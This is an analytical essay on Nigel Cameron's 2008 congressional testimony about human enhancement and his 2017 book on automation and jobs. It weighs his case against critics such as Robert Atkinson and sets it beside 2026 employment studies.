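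This reply is strong against Cameron's fifth set of questions, because Cameron never explained why a limit found in today's humans should apply to future ones. It is weaker against his warning about a race, because individual choice protects people poorly if their employers or governments expect them to keep up with enhanced rivals. Hughes accepted part of the worry about democracy. In a letter in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, he asked whether it would be acceptable for enhanced people to remove all their fellow-feeling for ordinary humans. He concluded that the need to preserve solidarity and equality would limit what transhumanists could permit. He and Cameron still disagreed about enhancement, but both thought that some changes to the mind could threaten a society of equals.

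Cameron told the subcommittee that Nordmann's European report offered a "useful counter-weight" to the American one. The European report, by a group of 25 experts, proposed engineering "for the mind and for the body" instead of engineering of the mind and body. A device that helps people monitor their own health would fit this aim, but an implant to raise a healthy person's intelligence would not. The group also doubted some of the predictions and warned that enthusiasts underestimated how complex thinking is.

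The group wanted Europe to invest in the technologies to benefit its economy and citizens, with public goals such as treating obesity. Cameron reported that the group was mainly concerned about cognitive science, but it also recommended that European governments expand their commitment to that field. The group's own distinction is not much clearer than Cameron's. One of its two examples of current research was a Swedish project on artificial hands that patients would control through brain signals, possibly with microchips in the nervous system. This is engineering of the body in any ordinary sense of the words, and few people would object to it.

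### Who should act?

Cameron said that these developments "undoubtedly require global assessment", because governments and companies on several continents were pursuing them and the results could affect the whole species. He cited UNESCO's Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights, which applies human rights principles to new technology, as a precedent. He noted that nobody had settled where the global discussion should take place, but he did not suggest a place or name an institution or rule for the assessment.

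Others were more specific. David Scott, the subcommittee's vice chair, had asked the witnesses which codes, treaties or protocols would work best. Metzl suggested a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that joined would share in the science, a committee of experts would track developments, and violations would bring sanctions. He admitted that the idea had serious problems and that it was too early to draft a treaty, so he proposed starting with a commission on the national security effects of genetics. Nordmann's group had recommended a permanent observatory to monitor research on converging technologies, and a strict separation between European research and military aims.

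Cameron told the subcommittee that his major concern was to "mainstream this conversation", and that he was taking no view on individual uses of the technologies. His position matched C-PET's preference for questions over answers, and it gave Scott nothing he could put into a bill.

Policymakers soon made less use of the idea of converging technologies. According to a workshop report from Science Europe, an association of research organisations, the European Commission used the term in one research programme but hardly mentioned it in the documents for the next, Horizon 2020. Nordmann himself said there that the concept had "in some sense disappeared" as a specific label in Europe, though officials thought the practice of combining fields had continued.

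### A small part for AI

AI was already one of Cameron's main concerns in January 2008, five months before the hearing, when he said it was "fast becoming science fact". Nanowerk's *IIT partners in global dialogue on tomorrow's technologies* (2008) also quotes him as saying that Americans had "hardly begun to think through" what such technologies would mean. He thought new developments would come "faster and faster", and that each could be as revolutionary as the internet.

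Cameron's testimony barely mentions AI. His written statement mentions "machine intelligence" once, when he describes the transhumanist hope that it might replace flesh-and-blood humans altogether. He used the phrase once more when he spoke, saying that the connection between the human brain and machine intelligence might prove the most significant question of the century. Both times his subject was what would become of human nature. He did not discuss what computers might do without any connection to a brain, or the effect of AI on jobs, which he later wrote a book about.

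Sherman had thought about AI much more. In his prepared statement he called "engineered intelligence" a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons. He meant intelligence beyond the human level, from either computing or biology. Intelligent computers would help people build still more intelligent ones, he wrote, in "a positive feedback loop". He said that the last time a higher intelligence appeared on the planet, it had gone badly for the Neanderthals. As early as 2000 he had told the House that he planned to propose a national commission on the subject.

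Cameron had some excuse, since the hearing was about biotechnology and Sherman said in his opening remarks that supercomputers were just outside its scope. But Sherman wrote about them anyway, and Cameron himself went beyond biotechnology in his written statement to discuss identification chips and the hazards of nanotechnology.

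## What did Cameron argue about robots and jobs, and how does it stand in 2026?

Nine years after his testimony to Congress, Cameron published a short book on AI and work, *Will Robots Take Your Job?* (2017). He argued that nobody could be sure new jobs would replace the ones machines took over, and that governments should agree on the risk and prepare for it. He still led C-PET at the time, but an editor at Polity Press had suggested the book, and he did some of the work on it as a visiting researcher at the University of Ottawa.

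### The argument of the book

Cameron complained in the preface that political leaders avoided the subject. A senior official at the US Department of Labor told him over dinner that nobody on her team was working on it. He got the same answer from someone at the AFL-CIO, the American federation of labor unions. He then asked what would happen if self-driving trucks left the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, with no members in ten or fifteen years, but the union side "seemed little concerned".

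The first chapter covers the jobs that machines were starting to do. These range from transport, law and finance to teaching, elder care and psychiatry, according to *Will robots take your job?* (Jandrić, 2017), a review in the journal *Prometheus*. Cameron also considered how automating one job could affect others. If driverless cars reduced car ownership, there would be less work for the people who make and repair cars. Safer roads would also send fewer patients to emergency rooms. A blogger's review, *Will Robots Take Your Job?* (Reading Glutton, 2017), quotes his conclusion that "it would be unwise to bet on any particular human function being 'secure'".

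Cameron expected automation to create a new "rust belt", like the old industrial region of the United States where factory closures ended many careers. He thought this would happen even if the economy eventually produced enough jobs, because a redundant truck driver can't simply step into a job that needs different skills. The old rust belt was concentrated in certain industries and places, but he expected the new one to affect hundreds of occupations at once, including highly skilled ones.

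He also considered a worse outcome, in which the new jobs never catch up with those lost. The book opens with John Maynard Keynes's definition of technological unemployment, which happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. If this happened, Cameron wrote, economic power would shift from workers to the owners of capital, and democracies would need new ways to share out income. He called this "a non-trivial risk" but admitted that it might be exaggerated or far off.

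In the last chapter, on preparation, Cameron wanted leaders to start a public discussion, governments to manage the transition, and schools and employers to train people differently. He also wanted governments to seriously consider alternatives such as universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, though the blogger quippe reports that he worried it could create further disparities.

### A 25 percent chance

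Cameron put the case for preparing most directly in *Will Robots Take Your Job?* (2019), an article for the Christian charity CARE. The article is dated June 2019, but it refers to the presidential debates of "last autumn", so he probably wrote most of it in 2017. He said people knew that there would be huge upheaval in labour markets and that there might also be a lasting net loss of jobs. He wrote of those who feared the lasting loss, "Let's say there's a 25% chance they are right," and concluded that the implications were enormous.

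Preparing for lasting technological unemployment can be worthwhile even if such unemployment is unlikely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a $50 billion programme today would reduce the resulting losses by $400 billion. If the chance of lasting unemployment is 25 percent, the expected saving is $100 billion, twice the programme's cost. The exact probability matters little here, since the programme is worth its cost at anything above 12.5 percent.

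The result changes with the programme, even though the disaster and its probability stay the same:

| Illustrative programme | Cost now | Loss avoided if the pessimists are right | Expected saving at 25% | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and effective | $50 billion | $400 billion | $100 billion | Yes |
| Expensive and effective | $150 billion | $400 billion | $100 billion | No |
| Cheap but weak | $50 billion | $100 billion | $25 billion | No |

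In his article, Cameron gives a probability and a very large possible loss, but he doesn't specify which measures to take, what they would cost, or how much of the loss they would prevent. His argument therefore supports looking for a good programme, but a government can't use it to judge whether it has found one.

His case is strongest for measures that would help whether or not enough new jobs appear. Suppose the weak programme is a retraining scheme that would also save $40 billion if enough jobs do appear, because workers would find them sooner. At a 75 percent chance, this adds $30 billion to the expected saving, bringing it to $55 billion and making the scheme worth its cost. A basic income designed for a world without enough work would help less if the work doesn't disappear.

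Cameron didn't explain where the 25 percent came from, but it wasn't an extreme figure for the time. In Pew Research Center's *Future of AI Robotics and Jobs* (2014), 48 percent of the experts surveyed expected automation to displace significant numbers of workers by 2025. However, the share of experts who expected displacement isn't the probability that it would happen.

Cameron was less careful about the upheaval, writing that "report after report" had suggested developed economies would lose between a third and a half of their current jobs within 15 to 25 years. The best-known source for such figures is a 2013 Oxford study, which estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk. That is an estimate of what machines might become able to do, and employers don't automate everything they can. A study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) put the figure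 at only 9 percent, largely because it looked at the separate tasks within each job. Cameron knew about the lower estimate, since a quotation at the front of his book includes both figures.

### Atkinson and the economists

Robert Atkinson, the president of the think tank ITIF, thought the fear of mass unemployment was a panic. Atkinson (2018) told a California state commission that at most about 8 percent of jobs were at high risk of automation by 2024. He argued that saving labour doesn't reduce total employment. When a company automates to cut costs, competition forces it to pass most of the savings on as lower prices. Customers then spend what they save on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. He said this holds whether productivity grows by 1 or 10 percent a year, and cited American data from 1929 to 2009 in which rising productivity usually accompanied rising employment.

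Atkinson's mechanism explains why people would go on spending, but their spending creates jobs only if the things they buy still need human labour. Cameron doubted that they always would. In a TEDx talk in Brazil, which Addington summarises in *A World without Work*, he suggested that machines would also do many of the newly created jobs. He pointed out that Kodak had 145,000 employees and Instagram only a handful. The comparison is weak evidence because it leaves out the people who make phones and run networks, and any jobs created when people spent the money they saved on film elsewhere.

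Atkinson answered that AI would remain narrow. He listed firefighters, barbers, executives and trial lawyers among the workers technology could hardly replace. If he was right, there would always be human work for the extra spending to pay for.

Economists were divided too. In Project Syndicate's *King Ludd is Still Dead*, the Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff thought history had largely confirmed his profession's view that displaced workers find other jobs, though sometimes after a long and painful adjustment, but he asked how much longer this would hold. Daron Acemoglu of MIT and his co-authors argued that the United States taxed equipment too lightly compared with labour, which encouraged automation that eliminated jobs without making the economy more productive. According to ITIF's *Is the United States Tax System Favoring Excessive Automation?* (2020), Atkinson replied that higher taxes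 on such equipment would hurt American competitiveness and wage growth.

Some critics also objected to acting early. IEA (2018), a paper from Britain's free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, warned that a basic income would be expensive, could discourage work and would give governments dangerous powers. It said that if technology caused major problems later, governments could cut taxes on employment income or deregulate the labour market. This is a fair reply to the 25 percent argument when a remedy works quickly. A government can cut a tax within a year, but changing what schools teach takes far longer, so delaying that change is riskier.

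Atkinson and Cameron were closer on policy than their language suggests. Atkinson also expected more workers to have to change occupations, and in a 2018 presentation he recommended better unemployment insurance, universal health coverage and more training. He opposed a robot tax and a basic income. In BRINK News' *Should We Fear the ‘Rise of the Robots’?*, he called for Congress to resume funding its Office of Technology Assessment, whose loss had helped create the gap C-PET hoped to fill.

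### "The stupid Luddite people"

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and economists often use the name for anyone who fears that technology will destroy jobs. Cameron took the title of his second chapter from Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary. Summers recalled that when he was a student at MIT, people divided those who discussed this fear into the smart ones, who dismissed it, and the "stupid Luddite people", who shared it. He had since come to doubt that the smart ones were right.

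Cameron answered that the label lets people dismiss an argument without considering it. He suspected that even union leaders kept quiet for fear of being labeled. He also pointed out that the economists David Ricardo and Keynes had foreseen the danger, and that Summers, the conservative writer Charles Murray and Bill Gates were now raising it.

Intelligent people have held this view, which is enough to answer an insult but doesn't make the view right. Lasting mass unemployment had not followed in the generations after Ricardo and Keynes wrote. A better defence is that Cameron did not ask anyone to stop the machines, whereas the original Luddites had tried to destroy them. He expected machines to make the world more prosperous and wanted governments to prepare for the consequences.

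### What reviewers thought

The most useful academic review is by Jandrić, then at the Zagreb University of Applied Sciences. He was editing *Education and Technological Unemployment* (Peters, Jandrić and Means, 2019) and had read more than 20 chapters for it. He thought Cameron's sections on individual professions were "far too short to provide new insights" but together gave a good overview. He liked that Cameron took Luddite arguments seriously without being a Luddite, because a consensus would have to include the people who made those arguments.

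Other academics were less receptive to books of this kind. The sociologist Judy Wajcman's *Automation* criticised the hyperbole in several of them. Fleming's *Robots and Organization Studies* (2018) cited Cameron but argued that repeated waves of computerisation had not made jobs disappear. The German sociologist Philipp Staab titled his 2018 review *Wer hat Angst vorm Eisenmann?* ("Who's afraid of the iron man?"), with a subtitle about Cameron wanting to teach readers to fear robots.

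General readers disagreed mainly about whether Cameron's uncertainty was a strength. A reviewer for the Shepherd Express, a Milwaukee newspaper, found it refreshing that he didn't pretend to know the future. Reading Glutton called the book "wishy washy". One reader in NetGalley's *Member Reviews* saw "a hodgepodge of anecdotes", but agreed that preparing was crucial and thought the policy ideas in the last chapter were a useful start. On the cover, Tom Standage of *The Economist* praised the book's risk-based approach. The cover also carries warm praise from Nagy Hanna, but he was a C-PET colleague whom Cameron thanks in the book, so his opinion is not independent.

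### Cameron's project more than C-PET's

C-PET held one known discussion about jobs. Cameron recalled in the preface that it included someone from the AFL-CIO, a leading government economist and the technology writer Marshall Brain, but he gave no date. Searches turn up no C-PET paper on automation, and none of C-PET's 2012 election calls was about the subject, although Cameron later criticised politicians for ignoring it at election time.

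Cameron did more on the subject under his own name. Besides the TEDx talk, he spoke to economists at the World Bank, and in October 2016 he gave an hour-long lecture, *Social Implications and the Future of Work* (Cameron, 2016), for the Faraday Institute, a Cambridge centre for the study of science and religion. His March 2016 talk in Ottawa was about political leadership on emerging technologies, and Fulbright Canada's announcement mentions AI and employment only as the subject of his next book. In that book, he thanked his C-PET colleagues for many conversations but said they bore no responsibility for his views.

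### The evidence by 2026

Cameron firmly predicted upheaval but called the end of full employment only a possibility. His 15-to-25-year period for the upheaval, counted from 2017, ends between 2032 and 2042, so it is too early for a final verdict on either claim. The 2026 studies can show whether the upheaval has begun and whom it has affected.

The clearest sign comes from the United States, where Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), at Stanford, found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This is a relative gap, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of these young people lost their jobs. The title of their paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and the effect they describe is concentrated among people early in their careers.

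The Banque de France found a similar pattern in *Generative AI* (October 2026). Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. This could be because employers kept their existing staff and hired fewer beginners, in which case headcount could still fall later as older workers leave.

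Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause, such as a weak economy. The American and French comparisons are harder to explain this way, because a general slowdown should affect exposed and unexposed jobs alike. A slowdown could still produce a gap between them if the exposed jobs were in industries already cutting back, as parts of the technology industry were in late 2022.

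So far there is some evidence of disruption but none of the mass unemployment that Cameron thought possible. The economist Daniel Susskind, whose earlier work on the professions Cameron used in his book, similarly saw few signs that AI was dramatically changing the number of jobs, but more signs that it was changing their nature (Susskind, 2025).

Atkinson's forecast for total employment has been more accurate than the pessimists', but his reasons for it have held up much less well. He told the California commission that AI could not make the complex decisions a three-year-old can, and that general AI was about as likely in the next century as an asteroid destroying the earth. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that develop them, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Cameron's warning against betting on any job being safe looks wiser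 today. If employment has held up because machines could do only a narrow range of work, its past stability is a weaker guide to the next ten years.

The new rust belt hasn't appeared in the form Cameron described. He worried that lorry drivers, bank clerks and paralegals would lose their careers, but the 2026 studies mostly point to young people struggling to enter work. A government that followed his advice in 2017 might well have built retraining schemes for redundant drivers, which would do little for a graduate who can't find a first job.
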